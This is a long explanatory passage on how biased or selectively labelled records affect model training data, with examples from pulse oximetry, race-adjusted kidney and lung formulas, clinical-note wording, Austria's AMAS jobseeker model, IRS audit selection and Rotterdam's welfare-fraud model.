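Doctors sometimes measure a patient's blood oxygen with both a pulse oximeter and an arterial blood test within minutes, so researchers can compare the two results. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* covers 9,023 such pairs from 1,061 patients. The oximeter missed low oxygen (occult hypoxaemia) in 9.6% of the pairs from Black children and 5.8% of those from white children. After adjustment for age, sex, the oximeter reading and how much drug support the circulation needed, the odds of occult hypoxaemia for Black children were 2.16 times those for white children.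 For adults, *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists a study of 26,603 intensive care patients that found occult hypoxaemia in 6.2% of Black and 3.6% of white patients.

Differences in lung disease cannot easily explain these numbers, since each patient's reading is compared with that patient's own arterial blood. But race is a crude proxy for skin colour, and other factors, such as poor circulation, also affect the readings. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* improves on the use of race by measuring skin tone with a spectrophotometer in 903 intensive care patients in England. It collected 11,018 paired readings from five models of oximeter. All five read too high when oxygen was low, which is when a false reading is most dangerous.

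Subtracting a fixed amount from every Black patient's pulse oximeter reading would not repair the data. In *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022), oximeters read 2.60 percentage points too high on average for Black patients and 1.71 points too high for all patients together. The gap between Black and white patients widened as the readings fell, so one correction could not suit every reading. Nor could it suit every skin tone within a racial category.

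Oximeter errors enter training data in several ways. When a model uses oximeter readings as inputs, a falsely high reading makes a patient look healthier than he is, and the error also carries information about race. In *Bias in vital signs*, a model predicted patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen with an AUC of 0.72 when the oxygen values came from an oximeter, and 0.60 when they came from an arterial line. Researchers also use oximeter readings to estimate missing arterial oxygen values. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* describes a neural network that does this, with a slightly larger typical error for Black patients than for white patients (88.7 against 84.6).

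Oximeter error does the most harm when it enters the label, as in a model trained to predict low oximeter readings, because the training data then contain nothing that could correct the error. A model trained to predict deaths may learn from those deaths that a reading of 93% is more worrying in some patients than in others.

One example is sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Clinics often count a breathing disturbance only if an oximeter shows a large enough drop in oxygen. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, compared this method with measurements of airflow and heart rate in two large studies. The share of disturbances that met this threshold was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one study and 20% lower in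 the other.

Two findings make it less likely that Black participants simply had milder apnoea. Scoring by heart rate showed no comparable racial difference. The heart-rate score was also associated with later heart disease or death among Black participants, while the oxygen-based scores were not significantly associated with either. A model trained on the oxygen-based scores would learn to underestimate apnoea in Black patients.

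The measurement error itself is much better established than its effect on treatment or the harm it causes. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, used a causal model to separate the effect of oximeter error on doctors' decisions from other ways race could affect them. In two large intensive care datasets, the error had very little effect on who went on a ventilator. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review that pools earlier studies, concludes that occult hypoxaemia is probably more common in Black patients but finds too little evidence for firm conclusions about unequal harm. Even if the error has little effect on ventilation, the readings may still be unsafe as training data, because a new model may rely on them more heavily than doctors do.

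The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator, warned about the problem in 2021. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) contains draft recommendations for manufacturers. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, these include testing more people, using both subjective and objective measures of skin colour, and collecting data from laboratory studies and everyday care. The agency has not finished the guidance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October 2026 that the final version was among the FDA's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. According to FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page, it will replace a version from 2013. The final guidance will not be legally binding, and it will not change the readings already on file.

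### Formulas that adjusted for race

Some values in a medical record come from a calculation. To check the kidneys, a laboratory measures creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and uses it to estimate how fast the kidneys filter. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation, once standard in American laboratories, raised the estimate by 15.9% if the patient was Black. A 2021 version has no term for race. For a man whose creatinine, *c*, is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the equations are:

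2009: 141 × (*c*/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age (× 1.159 if Black)

2021: 142 × (*c*/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Two 55-year-old men, one Black and one white, both have a creatinine of 1.4. Their estimated filtration rates, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size, are:

| | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| Black patient | 65 | 59 |
| White patient | 56 | 59 |

A kidney filtration rate that stays below 60 for at least three months indicates chronic kidney disease. Under the old equation, only the white patient has a rate below 60, although both men have the same blood results. A model trained on the old values learns to classify the white patient as possibly having kidney disease and the other man as healthy.

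In records that span the laboratory's change of equations, the Black patient's estimated kidney function falls by six points and the white patient's rises by three, even if neither man's creatinine changes. A model that treats falling values as a warning will wrongly classify the Black patient as declining and the white patient as improving.

This fault is easier to repair than most if the file still contains the creatinine result. Jeong and colleagues, for example, applied the 2021 equation to old creatinine results from general practices. But recalculation cannot change decisions based on the old number. If a doctor saw a result of 65 and did not record kidney disease or refer the patient to a specialist, the diagnosis and the referral are still missing.

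The old race adjustment was based on research data in which Black participants had faster kidney filtration, on average, than others with the same creatinine. But an average does not show that every Black patient needs the same correction, and race does not explain what causes the difference. Removing race also leads to errors. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 equation, compared it with direct measurements of filtration and found that its estimates were about four points too low for Black participants and four points too high for others. Direct measurement is therefore the best evidence of a real difference. Cystatin C, another blood marker, is a cheaper check, and Jeong and colleagues counted kidney function as low only when both markers agreed.

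A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, and the test report compares this with the amount predicted for someone of the same age, sex and height. Many older reference formulas predicted less for Black patients. A man who blows out 3.0 litres has a result of 75% of the predicted amount if the formula predicts 4.0 litres, but 88% if it predicts 3.4 litres because he is Black. The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral formulas in 2023, but the old percentages remain in patients' files.

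Average lung volumes differ between populations, partly because of body proportions and perhaps partly because of poverty and polluted air. A formula that predicts a lower normal volume for some populations treats the whole difference as healthy. Researchers can test that assumption by checking whether patients from different populations with the same volume in litres later have the same symptoms and survival. In a training dataset, keeping the volume in litres and recalculating the percentage of the predicted value is safer.

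### The wording of clinical notes

Clinical notes include subjective judgements about patients. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* gives "non-compliant", "poor historian" and "drug addict" as examples of stigmatising terms, and points out that clinicians can copy them from one note to the next. A model can then treat one doctor's remark as if several doctors had made it.

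In *Negative Patient Descriptors* (2022), Sun, Oliwa and colleagues searched 40,113 notes on 18,459 patients at a medical centre in Chicago for words such as "resistant" and "non-compliant". After adjustment for health and social background, the odds of having at least one negative description were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for white patients.

A more recent study of birth admissions, *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, also found higher odds of stigmatising language for Black patients, and it examined positive language too. After adjustment for clinical risk factors, Black patients had 19% higher odds than white patients of having notes that mentioned their preferences or respected their autonomy. Hispanic patients had 22% lower odds of having notes with language about power or privilege. A developer who deleted only the stigmatising words would leave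 these other differences in the notes.

Some negative descriptions in medical records are accurate. A patient described as non-compliant may have stopped taking his tablets, which would help predict whether he will return to hospital. Adjusting for illness helps to separate fact from prejudice, but it cannot show whether the doctor would have written the same about another patient. Pharmacy records can show whether the patient collected the tablets, but not whether he could afford them. A stronger test would be to have clinicians write up the same case with only the patient's race changed.

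Language models now draft notes and summaries in some hospitals. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* warns that such text reflects the biases of the human notes on which the models trained, but it makes this claim in its introduction and did not test it in its experiments. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence from predictive models in *Write It Like You See It*. They removed explicit mentions of race from clinical notes, and models could still identify patients' race from the remaining text, which human experts could not do accurately. In a simulation, models trained on the edited notes still reproduced existing racial differences in treatment.

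## Accurate records of unequal job prospects

When an employer pays a woman less than a man for the same work, the social insurance office may already have recorded both wages correctly. Better tests and instruments would make many medical records more accurate, but greater accuracy would not remove this kind of inequality from the data.

Public employment services face this problem when they use models to decide which jobseekers get training, wage subsidies or more of an adviser's time. The best-documented case is AMAS, a model that Austria's employment service developed, tested and defended in court for five years but never introduced nationwide.

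### What employment and tax registers record

Bach, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*, trained models on the German employment register, which covers about 80% of the labour force. The register records jobs, benefits, registered job searches and training schemes to the day. For each job, it also includes details such as the wage, the industry and whether the work was part-time. It leaves out the self-employed and civil servants, and includes marginal part-time jobs only from 1999. It does not record time spent looking after a child at home, so a few years of this will usually appear as a gap.

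Suppose a bookkeeper takes three years off after her first child and comes back for twenty hours a week. If she later loses her job, her file will accurately show a lower wage, less full-time work and a shorter employment history than that of a man who joined the firm on the same day. The German models used 157 features, including the wage in the last job and total time in full-time work.

In 2019, the economists Henrik Kleven, Camille Landais and Jakob Søgaard used Danish administrative records to estimate that having children creates a long-run gap of around 20% between women's and men's earnings. Roughly a third of the gap came from mothers leaving work, a third from their working shorter hours, and a third from their earning less per hour.

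Tax files can hide the same inequality. Married couples in Germany and the United States can file a joint return, and a dataset that keeps only their combined income doesn't show how much each spouse earned. In that dataset, a woman with no earnings of her own appears as well off as her husband until they divorce.

### How AMAS sorted jobseekers

Austria's employment service (AMS) started developing AMAS, a model for profiling job seekers, in 2016 and planned to require its advisers to use it from January 2021, according to the country's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the model from the developer's papers and the AMS's answers to official inquiries.

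The AMS appears to have collected no new data for the model. It combined jobseekers' reports about themselves with social insurance records, including employers' reports of past jobs. The features were sex, age group, citizenship, education, health impairment, care duties, occupation, the regional labour market, previous career and the length of current unemployment. The model did not include motivation, debt, addiction or housing.

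AMAS had two labels. The short-term label was at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term label was at least 180 days within two years. AMAS used both predictions to assign each person to one of three groups.

| Group | Predicted chance | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A | 66% or more on the short-term label | Less, because the AMS expected these people to find work anyway |
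| B | Everyone else | The most, including expensive training |
| C | 25% or less on the long-term label | Less from the AMS, with referral to an outside organisation |

The AMS said that, in its experience, expensive programmes did not significantly improve the chances of people in Groups A and C. It also said it had chosen the thresholds so that the model's mistakes would mostly put people in Group B, where they would still get support.

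The model had 96 versions, one for each combination of two labels, twelve lengths of unemployment and four kinds of jobseeker (those with complete records, those with fragmented ones, migrants and young adults). The developer's first paper gave the coefficients of an illustrative short-term version, in which being a woman had a coefficient of −0.14. Care duties lowered the score further, but only for women. The head of the AMS defended this by saying that care duties had hardly any observed effect on men's job prospects.

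*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) adds that the working system used stratification, which sorts people into groups with similar characteristics. The published regression was a simplified version of that system, so −0.14 is best read as a summary of how the system treated women.

### What −0.14 does to a score

Logistic regression adds up its coefficients as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A man with a 66% chance of finding work has log-odds of

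ln(0.66 / 0.34) = 0.663.

A woman who matches him on every other feature has log-odds of 0.663 − 0.14 = 0.523. Converting back to a probability gives

1 / (1 + e^−0.523) = 0.628.

Her chance is about 63%, so she goes into Group B and he goes into Group A. The same happens to every such pair where the man scores between 66% and 69%.

The coefficient caused a public controversy about discrimination, but at this threshold it benefits the woman, because Group B gets more support. At the other threshold, a lower score hurts her. If the long-term model had a coefficient of the same size, a man with a 26% chance would be in Group B and a matching woman, with 23%, would be in Group C. The −0.14 comes from the short-term model, which isn't used to assign people to Group C, so it can't be used to estimate how many women would have lost support this way.

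The rule on care duties may have described Austria accurately, since a child often interrupts a mother's career but not the father's. But a father raising two children alone got the same score as a childless man with the same record. If that score put him in Group A, the AMS would have assumed he needed little help.

### Testing AMAS on young people in Vienna

Achterhold and colleagues tested the model on data from a 2014 survey of young people who had registered as unemployed in Vienna, linked to administrative records. This left 678 people under 25, of whom they kept 30% for testing. They rebuilt the young-adult version of AMAS from its published coefficients and also trained their own logistic regression on the Viennese data.

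In the young-adult version, unlike the one that caused the controversy, being a woman raises the score (+0.20). Care duties, again counted only for women, lower it (−1.05). The AMS also could not assign people this young to Group C, so the model only sorted them into A or B. In the table below, precision means the share of people predicted to find work who did find it.

| | Recorded outcomes | AMAS | Retrained model | Retrained model with reweighting |
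|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | – | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Precision | – | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Women's lead over men in finding work, recorded or predicted | 9 points | 19 points | 30 points | 10 points |
| Women's false positive rate minus men's | – | 19 points | 23 points | 9 points |

An accuracy of 0.67 is poor here because about 66% of the young people did not find work under the short-term definition, so a model that predicted that no one would find work would have done about as well. The precision of 0.50 was also well below the 73% in the AMS's documentation.

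Young women found work more often than young men, by 9 percentage points, but AMAS overstated their lead as 19 points. The published ratios imply that it put about 21% of the women and 2% of the men in Group A. These were only about 20 people in a test set of about 200, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

In the American hospitals' care programme, a high score brought extra help, whereas in AMAS it meant less help. A model used this way can therefore harm women by overestimating their job prospects. A false positive here is, for example, a young woman whom the model rates as employable but who is still out of work seven months later, without the course that might have helped her. If the model wrongly puts a man in Group B, he gets help he didn't need and the AMS bears the cost.

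The label adds to this problem by counting 90 days of work as success, even if the job then ends. Achterhold and colleagues suggest that young women's higher re-employment rate might partly reflect more short-term jobs. If so, the record is accurate but does not reliably show who can do without support.

Reweighting changes how much each person counts in training. If sex and re-employment had been unrelated, re-employed women would have made up 13.7% of the sample. They made up 16.2%, so each of them counted as 0.137/0.162, or about 0.85 of a person, while each re-employed man counted as 1.15. This cut the retrained model's gap from 30 points to 10 and lowered its accuracy by three points. The method requires retraining, so the researchers could not apply it to AMAS. Instead, they adjusted its predictions afterwards, using different rules for women and men, which cut the gap from 19 points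 to 2 but lowered precision from 0.50 to 0.38.

Reweighting is meant to remove the recorded 9-point lead so that predictions are equal for women and men. This makes sense if the lead consists of insecure jobs, but less sense if young women in Vienna simply had better qualifications. The study does not establish which explanation is right.

### Comparing Germany and Flanders

A much larger study, *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2024), used German employment register data on 303,724 people who became unemployed between 2010 and 2016 to predict whether each spell of unemployment would last more than a year. The models were about as accurate for women as for men, but less accurate for foreign jobseekers, especially foreign men. Leaving sex and nationality out of the features had little effect on overall accuracy.

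*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, shows how much the gap in selection between foreigners and Germans depends on whom the service decides to support. In 2016, foreigners' spells of unemployment were 2 percentage points less likely than Germans' to last over a year. Selecting the 10% of spells that a logistic regression scored as highest risk picked foreigners' spells 7 points less often than Germans'. With the same records and scores, selecting the middle half, similar to the Austrian plan, picked them 20 points more often.

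Part of the 7-point gap came from model errors. Under the policy of helping people at high risk, the German models missed more cases of long-term unemployment among foreigners than among Germans.

The German label also has a weakness that matters for women. Bach and colleagues point out that a recorded spell of unemployment can end when a person stops dealing with the employment office, even if they have no job. A mother who gives up looking for work because she can't find childcare may then be counted as having avoided long-term unemployment.

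Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, studied a model from the Flemish employment service, VDAB, that predicts whether a jobseeker will be unemployed for more than six months. According to Kern and colleagues, the model was more accurate than a simple rule, but it wrongly classed migrants, disabled people and older people as high-risk more often than other jobseekers. This difference in false positive rates was larger than under the simple rule, even though the model did not use the sensitive characteristics directly.

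The models therefore erred in different directions. The Flemish model underestimated the job prospects of some disadvantaged groups, the German models often missed foreigners who needed help, and AMAS overestimated the prospects of young women. Whether an underestimate does harm depends on how the employment service responds. According to slides on the Flemish research in Maynooth University's *Digitalisation in Public Employment and Guidance Services*, discrimination matters differently if the service supports jobseekers than if it monitors them. Someone wrongly rated high-risk could get an early offer of training or an early check on whether they are applying for enough jobs.

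Belga's *Less than one-fifth of Flemish unemployed have a good chance* reports that the Flemish employment service VDAB used an AI model, together with advisers' assessments, on more than 213,000 registered jobseekers. Only 18% had a better than even chance of finding work within six months.

### The "harsh reality" defence

The AMS replied to its critics that AMAS showed the "harsh reality" of the labour market. Spelled out, its defence runs roughly as follows:

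1. The records correctly show who found work.
2. The model predicts this accurately, for women as well as men.
3. Women's lower chances come from employers and society, and the AMS did not create them.
4. Support should go where it does the most good, which is to people with middling chances.
5. Using sex to predict those chances is therefore realistic, and it does not discriminate.

The defence has some merit, because a service that assumed everyone had equal prospects could overlook the people who most needed help. The alternative to a model is an adviser's judgement, and the AMS said its advisers tended to rate people's chances lower than the software did. Kern and colleagues also cite studies from other countries in which models predicted long-term unemployment better than caseworkers did.

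The first premise is mostly true, but the records cover people whom the AMS was already helping to different degrees, so they reflect that help as well as the labour market. Achterhold and colleagues note that an AMAS score therefore estimates a person's chance of finding work if advisers keep allocating support as before. The AMS planned to use the score to decide who could manage with less help, but it does not estimate the chance of finding work without help.

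Allhutter and colleagues dispute the second premise. The developer's first paper reported precision of 80% to 84% for Group A and 81% to 91% for Group C, but only for selected versions of the model, and it gave no figures for people wrongly left out of a group. The features were also crude. Occupation had two categories, production and services, and the regression applied one deduction to all women, although employers in some sectors prefer to hire them. For a woman over 50 from a migrant family, the model added up several separate deductions without accounting for how the disadvantages might interact. The Viennese test supports these doubts about accuracy, at least for young adults.

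Allhutter and colleagues accept that discrimination by employers lowers women's chances, but object to how AMAS represents it. Nearly every feature describes the jobseeker, and the model used none of the data on employers' recruitment that the law allows the AMS to collect. An employer's reluctance to hire women over 50 therefore appears as the low "employability" of a particular woman, and the score directs the AMS's attention to her rather than to the employer.

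The fourth premise combines a choice about values with the factual claim that programmes do little for people with the worst prospects. Austria's Ombudsman Board, whose report Allhutter and colleagues quote, concluded that if the model's predictions of failure were right, the AMS's support had not improved these people's prospects. That could mean either that they cannot be helped or that the AMS had been giving them the wrong help.

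The value choice is whether public money should go where it produces the most jobs or to the people who are worst off. For women, German law leans towards helping the worst off. Kern and colleagues cite a provision of the social code under which employment support should remove existing disadvantages by improving women's chances. Under such a rule, a low score for a woman is a reason to give her more help.

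The claim that an accurate model cannot be biased therefore relies on two meanings of "biased": systematic error and unfair disadvantage to a group. A perfectly accurate model has no systematic error, but it may still put a group at an unfair disadvantage, because the same score can be used to justify giving a woman more help or less. The fifth statement does not follow from the first three, and the fourth requires evidence and a political decision, neither of which can be found in an employment register.

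### When predictions shape later records

Allhutter and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. The AMS planned to keep updating the model with new data, so a decision to withdraw support would affect the records later used to train it.

Suppose that 27% of some group find lasting work with support and 21% find it without. In a bad year the figure with support drops to 24%, the model puts the group in C, and the AMS withdraws the support. The economy then recovers, but without support only 21% find work. The retrained model correctly predicts 21%, so the group stays in C and an accuracy test would show no error.

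This happens only if support works. If 27% would have found work either way, the group returns to B as soon as the economy recovers. Most of the dispute is therefore about how much the programmes help, which a model trained to predict employment does not measure. Achterhold and colleagues consider it unethical to withhold support from people just to collect the missing data.

Some arrangements would have weakened the feedback loop. Advisers could overrule the model, and people under 25 kept full support whatever their group. The AMS also pointed to a policy of equal funding for women and men, but Allhutter and colleagues report that the policy had recently ended. They also doubt that advisers would correct many scores, since a study of a similar Polish system found that caseworkers hardly ever changed its classifications. AMAS never ran nationwide, so the loop remains a prediction.

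### Training only on recent data

If women's prospects are improving, older records make them look worse than they now are. Dropping those records can reduce this bias, but it also leaves a model with less data. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Historical bias in AI systems* (2020) uses a fictional company that picks customers by income to illustrate this. Australia's actual gender pay gap, measured by total pay, fell from 24.7% in 2014 to 20.8% in 2019. In the example, a model trained on data from 2015 wrongly rejects three women out of 20, and one trained on data from 2017 rejects two. A model trained on only the newest data rejects one woman and one man, because it has too few examples to learn from.

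The German researchers tried this on real records. They trained one set of models on data from 2010–2015 and another on data from 2015 alone, then tested both on data from 2016. The AUC of the best model fell slightly, from 0.770 to 0.763. The gaps between Germans and foreigners hardly changed. For the logistic regression, they were still 7 points under the high-risk policy and 20 points under the middle-risk policy.

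This isn't surprising, because a jobseeker's file from 2015 still includes the jobs, wages and gaps of earlier years, and employers still treated people unequally in 2015. The test covers only six years without a major economic shock, so it does not rule out a benefit from recent data where conditions have changed more. Recent data also help when the register has changed. For instance, a developer using German records from before 1999 would miss all marginal part-time jobs.

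### The ban and its annulment

Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020, with effect from 1 January 2021, when advisers were due to start using it. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's summary, the authority had two reasons, neither of which concerned the treatment of women. It found that the AMS lacked a sufficiently specific legal basis for this kind of profiling, and it considered the scores to be automated decisions, which European data protection law restricts. Advisers formally made the final decision, but only internal guidelines provided for this, and the authority thought that some advisers might simply adopt the score.

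The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS in December 2020. Three years later, the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside, and the case returned to the lower court. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban again. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court reasoned that advisers kept full authority to decide and could use other information to overrule the model.

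Eurofound writes that the ruling supports the continued use of AMAS, but the AMS had already deleted everything connected with the project in autumn 2020, because the ban covered storing the data as well as processing them. AMS head Johannes Kopf put the loss at around 2.5 million euros, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Kopf welcomed the judgment but said the AMS would not revive AMAS, since too much time had passed and anyone building such a system today would probably use AI instead of the old regression calculations.

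## Tax audits and benefit checks as training data

An employment register shows whether most jobseekers later found work, but a tax office usually knows that a return was wrong only if somebody audited it. Welfare offices learn about errors and fraud in the same way, and a hospital likewise has no result for a test that no doctor ordered. A model that picks people for investigation therefore learns from selective labels, which exist only for the cases somebody chose to check, so its training data reflect investigators' choices as well as people's conduct.

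### Two districts that err equally often

Suppose a city pays benefits to 1,000 people in each of two districts, A and B, and 100 people in each have made an error on their forms. Inspectors check people at random within each district, but they check three times as many in District A as in District B.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recipients with an error | 100 | 100 |
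| Recipients checked | 300 | 100 |
| Errors found | 30 | 10 |
| Errors found, as a share of recipients | 3% | 1% |
| Errors found, as a share of checks | 10% | 10% |

If the developer labels everyone without a recorded error as error-free, the model learns error rates of 3% and 1% and ranks people in District A as three times as risky. If inspectors then check only the highest scorers, all the errors they record next year will come from District A, and retraining will seem to confirm the ranking.

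Training only on people who were checked gives both districts the same error rate, 10%, but only because the inspectors chose at random within each district. If they had instead visited 100 people in District B whom neighbours had reported, and half the tips were right, they would have found 50 errors in 100 checks. A model trained on checked people would then rank District B as five times as risky as District A, even though people in both districts make errors equally often. The bias can run in either direction, and we can't tell which without knowing how the inspectors chose.

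### Who gets audited in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race or use it to select audits. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

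To get this figure, the researchers first had to estimate race. They used each taxpayer's first name (*F*), surname (*S*) and neighbourhood (*G*), together with public data on how common each is among Black people (*B*):

P(*B* | *F*, *S*, *G*) ∝ P(*F* | *B*) × P(*S* | *B*) × P(*G* | *B*) × P(*B*).

The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably not quite true. It gives each return a probability that the taxpayer is Black, and the researchers used these probabilities to estimate the audit gap in two ways. The first method splits each return between the groups, so a taxpayer with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. This gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The second fits a straight line to audit rates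 against the probabilities and uses its slope as the estimate, which gave a gap of 1.34 points.

The true gap should lie between the two estimates. Splitting returns mixes the groups, so it understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other people with the same estimated probability of being Black. The straight line overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, those with a higher probability are audited more often, perhaps because they are poorer. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include race, and found both patterns.

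Over two thirds of the gap came from unequal audit rates among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment through the tax system to workers on low and middle incomes. Only about a fifth arose because the IRS audits EITC claimants more than other taxpayers and Black taxpayers claim the credit more often. By the first method, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. For unmarried men who claimed dependants, the difference was more than four percentage points.

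### Random audits as a benchmark

Ordinary audits can't show whether Black claimants underpaid more, because they reveal underpayment only on returns that the IRS had already picked. But the IRS also audits a random sample of returns each year, almost line by line. Elzayn and colleagues pooled 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014.

With the random audits they could compare people who had underpaid by the same amount. For Black claimants who underpaid by an amount *k*, the chance of an ordinary audit is

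P(audit | *k*, *B*) = P(*k* | audit, *B*) × P(audit | *B*) / P(*k* | *B*).

The first term comes from ordinary audits, and the term in the denominator comes from random audits. Black claimants tended to underpay by more, but at every level of underpayment the IRS audited them more often than other claimants.

The researchers then treated the randomly audited claimants as the whole population and tested different ways of selecting 1.45% of them, the actual audit rate for claimants. They ranked people by total unpaid tax or by wrongly claimed credits alone. For each measure, they tried both the true amount, which no tax office could know beforehand, and a model's prediction based on roughly the information available to the IRS. The table uses the first method of estimating racial gaps.

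| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True wrongly claimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing what the model predicts reverses the gap. The IRS's main program for selecting these audits, the Dependent Database, looks for wrongly claimed credits, and the simulated model with the same aim produced audit rates close to the real ones. Much of the disparity therefore comes from the choice of label, as it did with the hospital model that predicted costs. The main effect of the selective labels in ordinary audit records was to make this hard to discover.

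The two labels capture different mistakes. Large overclaims usually involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and the random audits found errors involving dependants on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that marriage rates contribute, since a person who lives with a partner and helps support the partner's child often can't claim that child unless the couple marry. The largest amounts of unpaid tax come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately non-Black. A wrongly claimed credit can cost the government no more than the maximum credit, but the tax lost through hidden income has no such limit.

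The choice of label does not explain the whole gap. Ranking people by their true overclaims produced a gap of 1.08 points, compared with 1.75 when ranking by predicted overclaims and an actual gap of 1.96, so prediction errors probably widen it. One possible source of these errors is the birth records used to check family relationships, which more often lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

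The model that predicts total unpaid tax also has drawbacks. It selected Black claimants even less often than their true underpayment would justify. It would also raise the share of audits involving substantial business income from 3% to 93%. These audits cost the IRS about $370 each, compared with $23 for audits of other EITC returns. The extra unpaid tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but with a fixed number of examiners the IRS would have to audit fewer claimants. The simulations also leave out some purposes of auditing, such as deterrence.

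### When silence counts as an error

Even an audited return may have an unreliable label. The IRS conducts most EITC audits by mail and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the American government's spending watchdog, explains that the IRS then counts the audit as successful in changing the tax bill. Internal IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Because the agency uses past results to plan new audits, it may select the kinds of people who don't reply, whether or not their returns are wrong.

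GAO recommended calculating success rates without these cases. It also found that some of the Dependent Database's risk scores varied by sex and had not been updated since 2001. The IRS agreed to all six recommendations, but GAO still listed them as open in status notes from January 2025.

### What the IRS has changed

In a September 2023 letter to Congress, the IRS (2023) said its own work had confirmed the general findings on racial disparities. That month its commissioner, Danny Werfel, promised fewer mail audits of tax credit claims, a new risk score, two pilots of other selection methods and more action against dishonest tax preparers. In *Prepared Remarks*, Werfel (2023) added that the agency would use estimated race only to study audits afterwards, never to select people for them.

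The first promise led to far fewer audits. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the division that handles most EITC audits started 86,521 of them in the 2024 fiscal year, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. The cut spared many people an audit but did not necessarily make selection fairer. If a cut of that size had fallen evenly on the 2014 claimants, the audit rate would have dropped from 3.00% to 1.41% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.49% for everyone else. The gap between the rates would have halved, but Black claimants would still have been audited at 2.9 times the rate of everyone else.

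The IRS began using the new risk score in 2024. One pilot tests a machine learning model as a replacement for the Dependent Database's rules, and the other looks for false business expenses, following up the finding about total unpaid tax. The IRS has filled in many of the missing parental records, although more remain missing for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers. TIGTA mainly criticized the agency for not setting a measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS replied that it would monitor the demographics of audits every year.

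It is unknown whether the racial gap has narrowed. In September 2024, a Treasury advisory panel, the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), called the changes promising but could not tell from the available data whether they would work. Williamson and Chen (2026) report in *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* that the agency then lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025. Audits collected $3.5 billion less that fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. With fewer examiners, the IRS will find it harder to move from cheap audits by mail to audits of business income.

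### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. It picked an average of about 1,000 people a year for investigation. Some had to send in bank statements, and inspectors visited others at home, reportedly counting toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code through public records requests. The city refused to release the training data, then accidentally included them in the source code of some charts.

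The training data covered people whom the city had already investigated. Some came from random samples, but others came from anonymous tips, from earlier runs of the model or from "theme investigations" of particular groups. About half were labeled as having some kind of violation, compared with 21% of people in a random sample. The same label covered both deliberate fraud and honest mistakes.

The training data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880. The file contains no explanation of how those 52 were chosen. Yet age was by far the model's most important feature, and the model gave younger people higher risk scores.

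The model had 315 features, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance and about 20 measures of language. To isolate the effect of one feature, Lighthouse Reports made and scored copies of the dataset that differed only in that feature. For example, everyone was a woman in one copy and a man in the other.

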